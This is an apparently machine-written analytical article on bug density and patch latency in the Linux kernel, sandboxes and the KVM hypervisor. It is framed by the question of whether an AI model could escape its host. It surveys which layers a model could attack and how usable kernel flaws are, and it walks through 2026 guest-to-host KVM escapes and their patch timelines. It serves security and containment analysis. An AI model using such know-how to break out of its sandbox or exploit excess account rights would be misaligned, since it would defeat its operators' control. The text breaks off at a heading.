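# Bug density and patch latency in datacenter software used for AI

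## The software around a model and how its flaws are counted

Bug density and patch latency measure how exposed a computer system is to attack through errors in its software. A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another user's files or taking control of the machine. Bug density is the number of vulnerabilities per unit of code, usually per thousand or per million lines. Patch latency is the time it takes to fix a known flaw on the machines that have it. Both matter for AI because models run on datacenter servers, and the barriers between a model and the outside world consist largely of ordinary software. A model that tried to leave its host would need a flaw in that software or a mistake in its setup.

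### From the sandbox to the firmware

Suppose a model writes a short Python program to analyze a spreadsheet. The operator runs it in a sandbox, a closed environment that sits on top of several more layers of software. Few systems use all of these layers. The orchestrator spans many machines rather than sitting beneath one.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits the files, devices and network addresses that a program can use |
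| Container | Keeps a group of processes apart from others while all of them share the host's kernel |
| Guest kernel | Acts as the core of the operating system inside a virtual machine |
| Hypervisor | Runs several virtual machines (guests) on one physical machine (the host) and keeps them apart |
| Host kernel | Controls the memory, files, network and devices of the physical machine |
| GPU driver | Passes work from programs to the processors that do a model's arithmetic |
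| Orchestrator | Places and manages workloads across a cluster; Kubernetes is a common one |
| Firmware | Starts the machine and runs its components; includes the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer in the server that administers it remotely |

Sandboxes differ mainly in what stands between the program and the host kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products of three designs. A program in a container uses the host kernel directly, so it can reach a host-kernel flaw that any ordinary program can trigger. Google's gVisor adds a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, answers most requests itself and forwards few to the host. A microVM, a virtual machine with very few emulated devices, has its own full kernel, and code that takes over that kernel must still get past the hypervisor. A small attack surface limits which parts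 of the host a program can reach, but its size doesn't indicate how many bugs those parts contain.

### Sandboxed code and agents with accounts

How much of this software a model could attack depends on where it starts. Code in a sandbox has no account on the host and often no network connection, so to get out it needs a flaw in one of the layers that handle its requests. Andronchik and Lokhmakov study this case, in which an operator trusts the machines but not the code. They exclude attacks on the orchestrator.

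An agent with legitimate accounts inside a cluster starts with much more access. Its task may require it to submit jobs, call the orchestrator, read code repositories and log in to other machines. It can reach those systems without escaping from anything, so the flaws that matter most are those that give an ordinary account administrator rights. If its accounts already have more rights than the task requires, the agent may not need a flaw at all, a risk that vulnerability counts do not cover.

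### CVE, CVSS and the KEV catalog

Most public figures on vulnerabilities are based on CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public register that gives each entry its own number. The US non-profit MITRE runs the program and delegates the numbering to other organizations. By mid-2025 there were 458 numbering authorities in 40 countries, and many of them were companies that number flaws in their own products (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*).

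A CVE identifies a reported flaw but does not establish that it is serious, or even real. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies et al., 2025) traced 1,803 CVEs that academic papers had presented as their own findings. For 34% of them, the software's maintainers had either disputed the flaw or never publicly confirmed it.

Severity ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, an analyst fills in eight fields, and a formula turns them into a score. The fields cover where the attacker must be (for example, across a network or on the machine itself), how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to do something, whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

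The fields are more useful than the score for judging whether a model could leave its host. All else equal, a flaw that requires a local account scores lower than one that anyone on the internet can exploit, but an agent with an account already meets that requirement.

Analysts also fill in the fields differently. Zhang and colleagues compared numbering authorities' ratings with those made by the US National Vulnerability Database. For 194 of 266 authorities (73%), at least half of the flaws that both had rated differed in at least one field. Most of the disagreement concerned complexity, user interaction and impact, so the fields on access are somewhat more dependable, though they can still be wrong. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a 2026 flaw in Cloud Hypervisor, a program that runs microVMs, with a score of 7.2 in one official source and 9.1 in another. The two ratings differed only on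 whether the attacker had to be on the machine.

The KEV catalog lists vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA created it through a directive, *BOD 22-01*, that requires federal agencies to fix the listed flaws. CISA says a submission needs a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on mitigation. It acknowledges that such evidence is hard to get, because even a product's maker may not track early attacks and skilled attackers leave few traces. A flaw's absence from the catalog is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used it.

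Counts of exploited flaws also depend on who compiles them. The security firm VulnCheck, which keeps its own list, counted 495 CVEs with first evidence of exploitation in six months, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs from that period (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat analysts counted 141 for the first eight months of the year, apparently including only flaws both disclosed and exploited within those months.

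### Why a CVE count is not a density

Bug density covers every flaw in the code, including latent flaws, which nobody has reported. Two further quantities describe how flaws come and go. The discovery rate is the number of flaws people find in a given time. Flaw lifetime is the time between the change that introduced a flaw and the change that removed it. Nobody can list latent flaws, so researchers have to infer density from the public record, and the record is the product of three things:

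recorded flaws = flaws in the code × share that people find × share of those that get a number

Two programs can have the same number of CVEs in a year even if one has four times the flaw density of the other. For example, a hypothetical program of 100,000 lines might contain 200 flaws, of which researchers find 5% in a year, and every flaw they find gets a CVE. A second program of the same length might contain 50 flaws, of which researchers find 40%, and half of those they find get a CVE. Each program would have ten CVEs for the year.

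The share of flaws that people find depends on how hard they look, and that changed quickly in 2026. Greig gives Google's figures for all software, which rose from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by November 13, while another tracker had recorded 48,150 for all of 2025. It also quotes a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of the increase to searches with AI. Forecasters at FIRST, an association of security response teams, had already raised their estimate for the year to about 66,000, citing AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). New code will have added some flaws, but the number of flaws in the software already in use in January can hardly have doubled by August.

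The rules for assigning CVE numbers matter just as much. The Linux kernel project took over numbering its own flaws in February 2024. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, often without this being clear when the bug is fixed, so the team gives a number to any fix that might affect security. In *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, Jones (2024) writes from inside the team that three people initially read every patch and voted on it. They issued 863 numbers for 16,514 changes, or about 5%. The team does not rate severity, because a flaw that is unreachable on one system may be trivial to exploit on another. Most systems use only a small part of the kernel's code, and the documentation warns that many of its CVEs are irrelevant to any particular user.

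Other projects assign CVE numbers to far fewer flaws. Schloegel and colleagues point out that a company that numbers its own flaws may benefit from omitting some. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, avoids using CVE totals as an absolute measure because they may reflect a vendor's policy better than a system's security. Even well-run projects have had to decide what to count. The security team of Xen, an open-source hypervisor, asked its community which bugs deserved an advisory, because its written process had never defined a vulnerability and each advisory took up many people's time (Xen Project, *Request for Comment*).

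The unit of counting also varies. Some Xen Project advisories from July 2026 cover two CVEs each. Schloegel and colleagues note that processor flaws such as Spectre often get one CVE even though they require separate patches to firmware, operating systems and applications.

Some fixes appear in the count late or never. For four gVisor flaws, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Google had released the fix between 165 and 458 days before the CVE became public. If Google had never requested CVE numbers, the flaws would not appear in the register at all. These gaps also affect comparisons of CVEs by code size. In the same study, the container runtime runc has about 13 CVEs per million lines of code over two years, the microVM engine Firecracker has 24, and its smaller rival libkrun has zero. Libkrun's zero could mean that the code has no flaws, that nobody has looked for them, or that its developers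 fixed flaws without assigning them CVE numbers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think it most likely that nobody has looked, since they found no public program of automated testing for libkrun, and they decline to rank it.

Vulnerability researchers have long known about these problems. Steve Christey and Brian Martin, who maintained two of the large vulnerability databases, sorted them into four biases, which *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) summarizes: what researchers choose to examine, what gets published, how a database divides flaws into entries, and errors in analyzing them. The first bias also affects measurements of flaw lifetime, because they can include only flaws that someone has found, so the average omits those that stay hidden longest.

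### The four stages of patch latency

Once someone has found a flaw, it passes through four stages before a given machine is safe from it:

- **Discovery to report.** The finder knows of the flaw and the developers do not. A finder who means harm may never report it.
- **Report to fix.** The developers confirm the flaw, then write and test a correction. Until they finish, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet.
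- **Fix to release.** The corrected code exists, but operators cannot yet install it as part of a normal version.
- **Release to installation.** Operators test the new version, schedule it and often restart machines.

Discovery dates are rarely public, so measurements of patch latency usually start at the report, but the report date can be missing too. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder and the developers keep a flaw private until its fix is ready to publish. The advisory and the fixed version then come out on the same day, so a naive calculation gives a delay of zero. Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat these zeros as a sign of an orderly process, not as a measure of how fast the developers worked. For the gVisor flaws, the same calculation gives negative delays.

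Garrity (2026) found that in the first half of 2026, 23.43% of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list showed signs of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published, so publication is not a safe starting point either. The last stage adds its own danger because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Greig reports that Google's analysts suspect attackers of using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions. The last stage can also be by far the longest, ranging from zero to more than 471 days among the products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined.

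### Little's law

A result from the mathematics of queues connects patch latency to the number of flaws open at any moment. Little's law states that

L = λW

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one stays. Here the items are reported flaws that a machine has not yet had fixed. If 12 relevant flaws a year affect a machine and each stays open for 43 days on average, then L = 12 × 43/365, or about 1.4 open flaws at any time. These numbers are only an illustration. "Relevant" is an important restriction, since most of the kernel's CVEs, for instance, would not count for a given machine.

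*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. In a plot of the number of open flaws over a period of length T, the area under the curve is A flaw-days. If N flaws arrive during the period, the average number open is L = A/T, the arrival rate is λ = N/T, and the average waiting time is W = A/N. Multiplying the last two gives A/T, which is L. The law works because, while a flaw is open, it adds to both the count and its own waiting time. It holds whether arrivals are regular or clumped, and however unequal the waiting times are, as *Little's Law* (2026) emphasizes.

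W has to be the mean. Many reports on patching instead give the median, the time by which half the fixes are in place, which can be badly misleading when a few fixes take very long. Suppose that 11 of the 12 flaws stay open for 14 days each and the last for 362 days. The mean is 43 days and the median is 14. Putting the median into the formula gives 0.46 open flaws, a third of the true figure. Little also shows that the law applies separately to each class of item. Here the 11 quick fixes account for 0.42 open flaws on average and the slow one for 0.99, so the error comes from the slow fix. A survey that drops machines still waiting for their fix, because they have no closing date, also gives slow fixes too little weight.

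The average does not show how the open flaws are spread over time. If flaws arrived independently and at random, a machine with an average of 1.4 would have none open about 24% of the time. In practice they often arrive in batches. Xen Project, for example, published at least five advisories at noon on July 28, 2026. Batches lead to longer periods with no open flaws, separated by days with more of them open at once. The law does not predict the future, but it does show the effect of a higher discovery rate. At 24 relevant flaws a year and the same 43 days, the average doubles to 2.8.

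All this concerns reported flaws. The same arithmetic applies to latent flaws, where λ is the rate at which developers introduce them and W is the time they go unreported. A project that gained 100 flaws a year that stayed hidden for five years on average would contain about 500 latent flaws at any time. That number would fall only if developers introduced fewer flaws or people found them sooner, so faster patching would not change it.

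## Recorded flaws in the Linux kernel and their age

Most of the other layers depend on the Linux kernel. All the containers on a host share it. The KVM hypervisor and GPU drivers run inside it, so an error in either can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Flaws in the host's kernel matter most for plain containers, since microVMs and gVisor keep most of a program's requests from reaching that kernel.

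### Counts since February 2024

Administrators had to deal with four to six kernel CVEs a week until February 2024, when the kernel project began assigning CVE numbers to its own flaws. The weekly count then rose to about 55, according to Leemhuis's *Linux*, an article on the complaints that followed. *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, by Greg Kroah-Hartman, gives about 100 a week for 2025. Kroah-Hartman maintains the kernel's stable versions and belongs to the team that assigns the CVE numbers.

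The team used its 10,000th number around the end of 2025. It had rejected 254 of them, which left 9,746 valid CVEs. Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, broke them down by the year in which developers fixed the flaw:

| Year of fix | CVEs assigned |
|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 19 |
| 2021 | 732 |
| 2022 | 2,041 |
| 2023 | 1,464 |
| 2024 | 3,069 |
| 2025 | 2,421 |

The team issued all of these CVE numbers after February 2024, so 4,256 of them (44%) went to fixes that were already in the kernel when 2024 began. The split is more even by year of issue. At 100 a week, 2025 accounts for about 5,200 CVEs, which leaves about 4,500 for 2024.

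The Linux kernel team published 2,308 more CVEs in the first half of 2026, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026). That pace was slightly slower than in 2025, but the team then published 432 within two days in July, SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports.

Counts per kernel release show the change more clearly, because they don't depend on when the team issues its numbers. A chart by Kroah-Hartman shows an average of about 500 CVEs per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19. From the same chart, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) reports more than 1,500 for version 7.2, and Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports nearly 2,000. A new version comes out every eight or nine weeks, so the old average equals about 3,000 fixes a year,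 which matches the table's figure for 2024. At the rate for 7.2, the total would be between 9,000 and 12,000 a year.

The chart counts flaws that developers fixed during each cycle, many of them in old code, so it does not show that new versions are worse. Kroah-Hartman hinted that better bug-finding tools caused the increase, and press reports credit AI. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) quotes the news site Phoronix, which describes most of the additional flaws as low-priority and often in old or obscure drivers.

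Andronchik and Lokhmakov give a much lower total, about 3,500 kernel CVEs in the 24 months to May 20, 2026. The team's pace would give around 10,000. Their count comes from the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds kernel entries late. Their sample for May 2025 grew from 28 to 86 in the six weeks between two searches. This delay lowers their count but may not explain the whole gap. Late numbering may account for some of the rest, since a search by the year in the CVE number would miss the 4,256 older fixes. The team's totals are the better guide because the team issues the numbers.

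### What a kernel CVE stands for

The kernel's CVE team assigns a CVE number to any fix that might affect security, which came to about one patch in twenty in the first release it reviewed. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the team normally assigns a number only once a fix is in a stable version, it ignores flaws found only in versions the project no longer supports, and only the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel can dispute an entry. The CVE list therefore leaves out flaws that developers know about but have not fixed, and flaws that a distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu introduced through its own changes.

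Gutmann (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, calls the policy "malicious compliance" and suggests that the July batch might contain one security problem among hundreds of corrected typing errors. That is an exaggeration, given how few patches receive a number, but Gutmann is right that nobody can tell which entries matter without analyzing each one. According to Linuxiac, Kroah-Hartman defends the policy by arguing that companies such as Apple and Microsoft submit only the flaws they consider serious, while an open-source project has to report everything because it cannot know how others use its code. On this account, the kernel's list is more complete than most, but each entry is less informative.

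Severity scores do little to distinguish one kernel flaw from another. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,464 kernel CVEs and found that more than 95% of the rated flaws had the same values in five fields: local access, low complexity, low privileges, no action by a user, and no spread beyond the flawed component. Outside databases, not the kernel team, usually supply these ratings.

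### How long kernel bugs stay hidden

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag that names the change that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected every such tag from April 2005 to January 2026 and subtracted the date of the faulty change from the date of the fix to get each bug's lifetime. Across the 125,183 resulting pairs, the mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years. 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. The oldest, a buffer overflow in the kernel code for a network configuration tool, lasted 20.7 years.

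Lifetimes vary with the kind of bug and the part of the kernel:

| Group | Mean lifetime (years) |
|---|---|
| Race conditions (errors that depend on timing) | 5.1 |
| Use-after-free errors (use of memory already released) | 3.2 |
| SCTP, a little-used network protocol | 4.0 |
| Memory management | 1.8 |
| GPU drivers | 1.4 |
| BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel | 1.1 |

Most of these bugs are not known vulnerabilities, and only 158 of the records mention a CVE. The tags cover only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix, and Qu suspects that well-documented bugs are more serious than average. The mean is too low because a bug introduced in 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years, and because the data exclude bugs that nobody has found.

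Qu tries to avoid this problem by measuring the share of bugs that developers fixed within a year. That share rises from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. Detection has probably improved, but the 0% figure is hard to believe. Few developers may have used the tag in 2010, in which case bugs that they fixed quickly would have left no record.

Przymus and colleagues found a much longer median, 5.4 years from introduction to fix. They looked only at CVEs in six long-term branches, which are older kernel versions that the project keeps repairing for years. Bugs that developers catch before a version ships never enter these branches. They also counted a flaw again for each affected version, which gives more weight to old, widespread flaws. Their dates are approximate because the kernel's current change history begins in April 2005, and many flaws trace back to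 its first entry. For a server running a released kernel, this study is still a better guide than Qu's, which includes many bugs that were fixed before any server ran them.

The median time from a flaw entering the code to its fix was 3.0 years in branch 6.12, the newest of the six, and 7.3 years in branch 5.4, the oldest. Przymus and colleagues conclude that newer kernels get fixes sooner. But part of the difference comes from the way they measure, because most flaws in a branch are at least as old as the branch, and 5.4 dates from 2019. They also found that severity had almost no relation to the time until a fix. Because that time includes the years before anyone notices the flaw, this mainly means that people do not find severe flaws any sooner. It does not show that developers are slow to fix severe flaws once they know of them.

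### Continuous testing with syzbot

Automated testing probably explains some of the variation in lifetimes. Syzkaller, a program released in 2015, sends the kernel large numbers of generated requests and checks for crashes and memory errors. Google's syzbot service runs it continuously on current kernels and publishes what it finds. Qu notes that this method works well for requests that programs make directly but less well for network protocols, where a bug may appear only after a long and valid exchange of packets. This is consistent with the short lifetimes of BPF and GPU bugs and the long lifetimes of SCTP bugs, although Qu's data show only a correlation.

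Many of syzbot's findings are public before a fix exists, and under the kernel's policy these get no CVE number until a fix reaches a stable version. CVE records therefore can't be used to measure how long syzbot's findings stay open, and a count of unpatched CVEs on a machine omits all findings still waiting for a fix. Many of the findings are plain crashes, which stop a machine but would not let a program escape a sandbox.

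### A rough density

The kernel had more than 40 million lines of code in October 2025, according to Przymus and colleagues. Dividing their 9,746 CVEs by 40 million gives about 244 per million lines. Over two years, the container runtime runc had 13 per million and the microVM engine Firecracker had 24. The kernel's broad policy for assigning CVE numbers could account for much of the difference.

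Developers have already fixed these flaws, but Little's law gives a rough estimate of how many others remain hidden. If developers introduce flaws at the rate they fixed them in 2024, about 3,069 a year, Qu's mean lifetime of 2.1 years implies about 6,400 hidden flaws at any time. The mean lifetime of CVEs in branch 6.12 was 5.1 years, which implies about 15,600. These estimates equal 160 and 390 hidden flaws per million lines.

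Both figures are probably low because the lifetimes leave out flaws that nobody has found. If developers keep up the 2026 pace, fixing at least 9,000 flaws a year and introducing about 3,000, they will clear even the larger stock in less than three years. A longer surge would mean there were more hidden flaws than estimated, or developers were adding them faster.

A program in a container can use only some of these flaws. Nearly all the rated ones need just local access and low privileges, which such a program often has, so the access requirements exclude few. The effects exclude more, since analysts rated 97% of the flaws in branch 6.6 as highly damaging to availability, which usually means a crash, but only 27% as highly damaging to integrity, which means an attacker can alter data.

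In a message with the same title as Gutmann's, Alsawaf (2026) reported using several AI models to sort the 481 kernel CVEs published between July 1 and July 23, 2026. Alsawaf works on the kernel at CIQ, which produces a Linux distribution. The models set aside 214 CVEs based on their descriptions, another 204 after reading the fixes, and 36 more after studying the surrounding code, leaving 27. Finally, a model tried to refute each remaining finding, and the report listed nine as serious, all of which depended on particular hardware, services or settings.

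If the same shares held for all 9,746 CVEs, the density would fall as follows:

| Flaws counted | Share | Number | Per million lines of the whole kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assigned CVEs | 100% | 9,746 | 244 |
| High damage to integrity | 27% | about 2,600 | 66 |
| Still serious after the models read the fix | 13% | about 1,280 | 32 |
| Still serious after study of the code | 5.6% | about 550 | 14 |
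| Listed as serious at the end | 1.9% | about 180 | 5 |

None of these rows directly measures whether flaws can be reached from a container. Alsawaf asked whether a flaw justified an emergency update on ordinary servers, and some of the answers don't apply to containers. The models dismissed several flaws because a fix already existed, but that is true of nearly every kernel CVE and does not help a machine that lacks the fix. They also left out at least two flaws that can be reached in a default setup, because these did not seem to give full control. Later rounds corrected two overrated flaws, but nobody measured how many the models underrated. The last row is therefore probably too low for a container, and the third may be more accurate.

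Cutting off access to parts of the kernel reduces the number of usable flaws without improving the code that remains reachable. If a container could reach 5% of the kernel's code, and that code held 5% of its flaws, the density there would still be 244 per million lines.

### The Dirty Frag fix

Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws in the kernel's networking code, one in its IPsec encryption support and one in the RxRPC protocol. Both involve mishandled shared memory and can give a local user administrator rights. TechSpot reports that Dirty Frag had been in the kernel for at least nine years and was the second flaw of this type made public within two weeks. The first, Copy Fail, was in the kernel's cryptography interface and was also nine years old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026). Copy Fail had a CVSS score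 of 7.8, and Alsawaf cites it as an example of how poorly such scores identify the flaws that matter.

Hyunwoo Kim found Dirty Frag in late April 2026 and reported it to the kernel's maintainers on April 30. Coordinated disclosure broke down on May 7, when someone unconnected with the report published an exploit for the IPsec flaw. DevOps Daily's *Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284 + CVE-2026-43500)* (2026) reports that a fix for that flaw entered the networking developers' code the same day, while the RxRPC fix was still pending.

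Networking fixes normally go from there into the main kernel, and maintainers then copy them into the stable branches. By May 13, the stable versions 7.0.6 and 6.18.29 contained the RxRPC fix, according to *Linux 7.0.6 and LTS 6.18.29 Released*, a page on a minor website. The fix therefore reached these stable versions within six days of public disclosure. A variant called Fragnesia became public on the same day. The University of Cologne (2026) warned its users that the variant required further kernel fixes, so administrators who had already updated had to update again.

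Distributions build their own kernels and have to add each fix to them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the major distributions rushed to do so after the exploit appeared. However, they support many kernels, and some get fixes later than others. *Ubuntu Security Update USN-8569-1* covers Dirty Frag for one of Ubuntu's kernels, and a copy of it dates from July 26, so the fix for that kernel came no more than 80 days after disclosure, and possibly much sooner.

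Fixes for flaws that attract less attention reach users in large batches. A Debian kernel update of May 13 covered 399 flaws, and Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260513116* (2026) rates 85% of them as low in severity. A SUSE update of June 3 covered 205, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026060354* (2026). Batching reduces testing and restarts, but it delays the fixes that are ready first.

Some fixes take years to reach users. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026052679* (2026) lists 75 flaws in a SUSE update of May 26, 2026, including a locking error in a network driver whose CVE number begins with 2022. The kernel team numbers CVEs by the year developers fixed the flaw in the kernel's own code, so SUSE's update came more than three years after the fix. The flaw lets a local user disrupt the machine but not take it over. SUSE may at first have had no reason to treat the change as a security fix, because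 the kernel team cannot have issued the CVE number before February 2024.

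## Escapes from the KVM hypervisor in 2026

KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) is the part of the Linux kernel that lets Linux act as a hypervisor. The code in a virtual machine, or guest, runs directly on the processor, and KVM takes over when that code reaches an operation only the host may perform. A separate program, often QEMU, imitates disks, network cards and other devices. QEMU runs as an ordinary process on the host, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it gains only that process's rights, whereas a flaw in KVM can give control of the host and every other guest on it.

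Google Cloud and Android rely on KVM, according to The Hacker News (2026). The French cloud company OVHcloud does too, and its tens of thousands of hosts run about a million virtual machines, according to *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign* (Levrard, 2026). Firecracker and other microVM engines also use KVM.

### Earlier counts of hypervisor flaws

*Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers* (Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee, 2013) classifies 59 reported flaws in Xen and 38 in KVM by where the attacker starts, which hypervisor function contains the flaw, and which part of the system the attacker compromises. Device emulation accounted for more flaws than any other function.

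*An Empirical Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Virtualization Technologies* (Gkortzis, Rizou and Spinellis, 2016) grouped hypervisor and container CVEs by type of error and found that the two technologies had many weaknesses in common. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST published *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data*, which counted 83 Xen flaws and 20 KVM flaws from 2016 and 2017.

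NIST's figures work out to about 42 flaws a year for Xen and 10 for KVM. Like other CVE counts, they don't show that KVM was four times safer. All three studies also included many flaws that nobody turned into a working escape. There are fewer flaws from 2026, but researchers have tested what attackers can do with them.

### Four flaws published between June and November

Hyunwoo Kim, who also found Dirty Frag, found the first three flaws in this table. Exploiting any of the four requires root (administrator) access inside a guest.

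| | ITScape | Januscape | Zapscape | CVE-2026-99312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2026-46316 | CVE-2026-53359 | CVE-2026-64561 | CVE-2026-99312 |
| Processors | arm64 | Intel and AMD | AMD, and Intel with one further setting | AMD |
| In the code since | April 2024 | August 2010 | Linux 5.9 (October 2020) | 2022 |
| Age at fix | 2 years | 16 years | Nearly 6 years | Nearly 4 years |
| Needs nested virtualization | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
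| Reported to kernel developers | – | – | July 11 | October 21 |
| Fixed in the main kernel | June 5 | June 19 | July 21 | November 2 |
| Published | June 10 | July 6 | August 6 | November 18 |
| Demonstrated effect | Control of the host | Crash of the host | Control of the host | Reading and changing the host's memory |

The dates for ITScape come from *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* and the timeline in *Security Advisories*, both by VirtFusion, which makes software for managing virtual machines. The timeline omits the dates when ITScape and Januscape were reported. It also puts the Januscape fix on June 16 and the publication of Zapscape on August 4. The differences are small and may come from counting different events. For example, Zapscape received its CVE number on August 4, according to The Hacker News (2026).

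All four flaws involve memory that the host had already released. Errors of this kind lasted 3.2 years on average in Qu's data on kernel bugs, compared with about seven years for these four, although Januscape accounts for more than half of their combined time. It remained in one of the most closely examined parts of the kernel, including during two years when Google offered rewards for KVM escapes.

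The evidence for an escape is stronger in some cases than in others. Kim's public demonstration of Januscape only crashes the host. OVHcloud's engineers confirmed this on an unpatched machine, which crashed in about two minutes. Kim says that a second, unpublished version takes control of the host. According to VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*, Google's reward program paid Kim the amount reserved for a complete escape, which supports this claim. Kim's public demonstration of Zapscape does gain root on the host, but on one kernel version and one make of processor. Kim says it would need adapting to work in a real cloud.

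A crash stops every guest on the machine, though it would not let a model escape its host. Levrard puts the number of guests at several hundred on some of OVHcloud's cheaper servers.

Nobody has reported an attack that used any of the four escapes. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026), for instance, said on July 8 that there were no reported attacks using Januscape, two days after Januscape was published. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that CVE-2026-99312 has not been used, because no guidance exists on how to detect past attempts.

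### How quickly the fixes arrived

Kernel developers fixed Zapscape 10 days after Kim reported it, and CVE-2026-99312 in 12 days. They waited to say what they had fixed, so the corrected code was public for 5 days before the announcement of ITScape and for 16 or 17 days before each of the others. During that time, anyone who read the changes closely could have recognized them as security fixes.

VirtFusion's timeline shows when distributions released each fix. Counted from the date of the fix in the main kernel, as given in the table above, the delays were:

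| Distribution | ITScape | Januscape | Zapscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 | 16 days | 16 days | 16 days |
| AlmaLinux 9 | 31 days | 20 days | 3 days |
| Rocky Linux 9 | 36 days | 24 days | 6 days |

AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux released the Zapscape fix before August 1, when Kim privately notified the distributions' shared security list. Their users could install it more than a week before the flaw became public. ITScape was published before the distributions had released a fix, and users of all three waited between 11 and 31 days after publication for one.

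An update that fixes Januscape may still leave a closely related flaw, CVE-2026-46113, open. VirtFusion warns that both flaws are in the same part of KVM and that a host needs both fixes. Kernel developers had fixed CVE-2026-46113 in May, but an administrator who checked only for Januscape's CVE number could miss it.

### The history of CVE-2026-99312

A security fix introduced CVE-2026-99312. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) gives most of the dates:

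- **2022:** Developers repair CVE-2022-3344, a different flaw in nested virtualization. Their patch is incomplete and creates a new flaw, which stays in the kernel for just under four years.
- **By October 21, 2026:** Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security finds the new flaw and reports it to the cloud company DigitalOcean through its reward program. DigitalOcean confirms that it works on its hosts and treats it as critical.
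- **October 21:** The maintainers of KVM receive the report.
- **November 2:** They add a fix to the kernel's main code.
- **November 17:** The fix comes out in stable kernel versions.
- **November 18:** Terra Security publishes its analysis.
- **November 19:** DigitalOcean publishes its own account. By then it has applied a live patch, which changes a running kernel without a restart, to its whole fleet.

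Yomtov's team used an ordinary rented virtual machine on one of DigitalOcean's shared servers to read about 127 GB of the host's memory, which can include other customers' data. The team tried changing memory only on its own server, where no customer could be harmed. A virtual machine on that server changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory, and a monitoring program on the host confirmed the change.

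DigitalOcean's customers did not have to do anything. Companies that run their own hosts depended on their Linux distributions for the fix, and KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* reported on November 21 that some distributions had not yet released it.

The first stable versions with the fix came out 27 days after the flaw was reported to the maintainers, which is about 2% of the time the flaw had existed. Faster patching could have shortened only those 27 days. The case also shows a risk in patching faster, because every fix changes the code and a hurried one may add a flaw.

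### Scores from 5.6 to 8.8

The Linux kernel's CVE team gave CVE-2026-99312 a CVSS score of 8.8, while Red Hat's preliminary score was 5.6. The kernel team rated the attack as simple and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. Red Hat rated the attack as complex, as KBY Technologies notes, and expected it to harm only availability, through a denial of service.

These two disagreements are enough to explain the whole gap. Assume that both organizations chose local access, low privileges, no action by a user, and damage that spreads beyond the flawed component. The version 3.1 formula then gives:

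| Complexity | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High in all three fields | 8.8 |
| High | High in all three fields | 7.8 |
| High | High for availability only | 5.6 |

Yomtov's tests contradict the last row, since reading the host's memory harms confidentiality and changing it harms integrity. Complexity is more a matter of judgment. Red Hat may change its score after finishing its analysis, but the higher rating better fits the published evidence for a host that runs untrusted code.

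KBY Technologies suggests that low scores for this flaw reflect how few machines are exposed. The Register, a technology news site, similarly called the flaw modest because it affects only AMD machines with nested virtualization. Under the CVSS rules, however, analysts should assume that the system has the vulnerable configuration, so the score is meant to describe an exposed machine. Operators must check separately whether their own machines are exposed.

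Other KVM flaws show similar differences. Januscape and Zapscape have almost the same requirements, and Kim reports the same worst effect for both. SUSE gave Januscape a score of 8.8, and Red Hat gave Zapscape a preliminary score of 7.0.

### Nested virtualization as a condition

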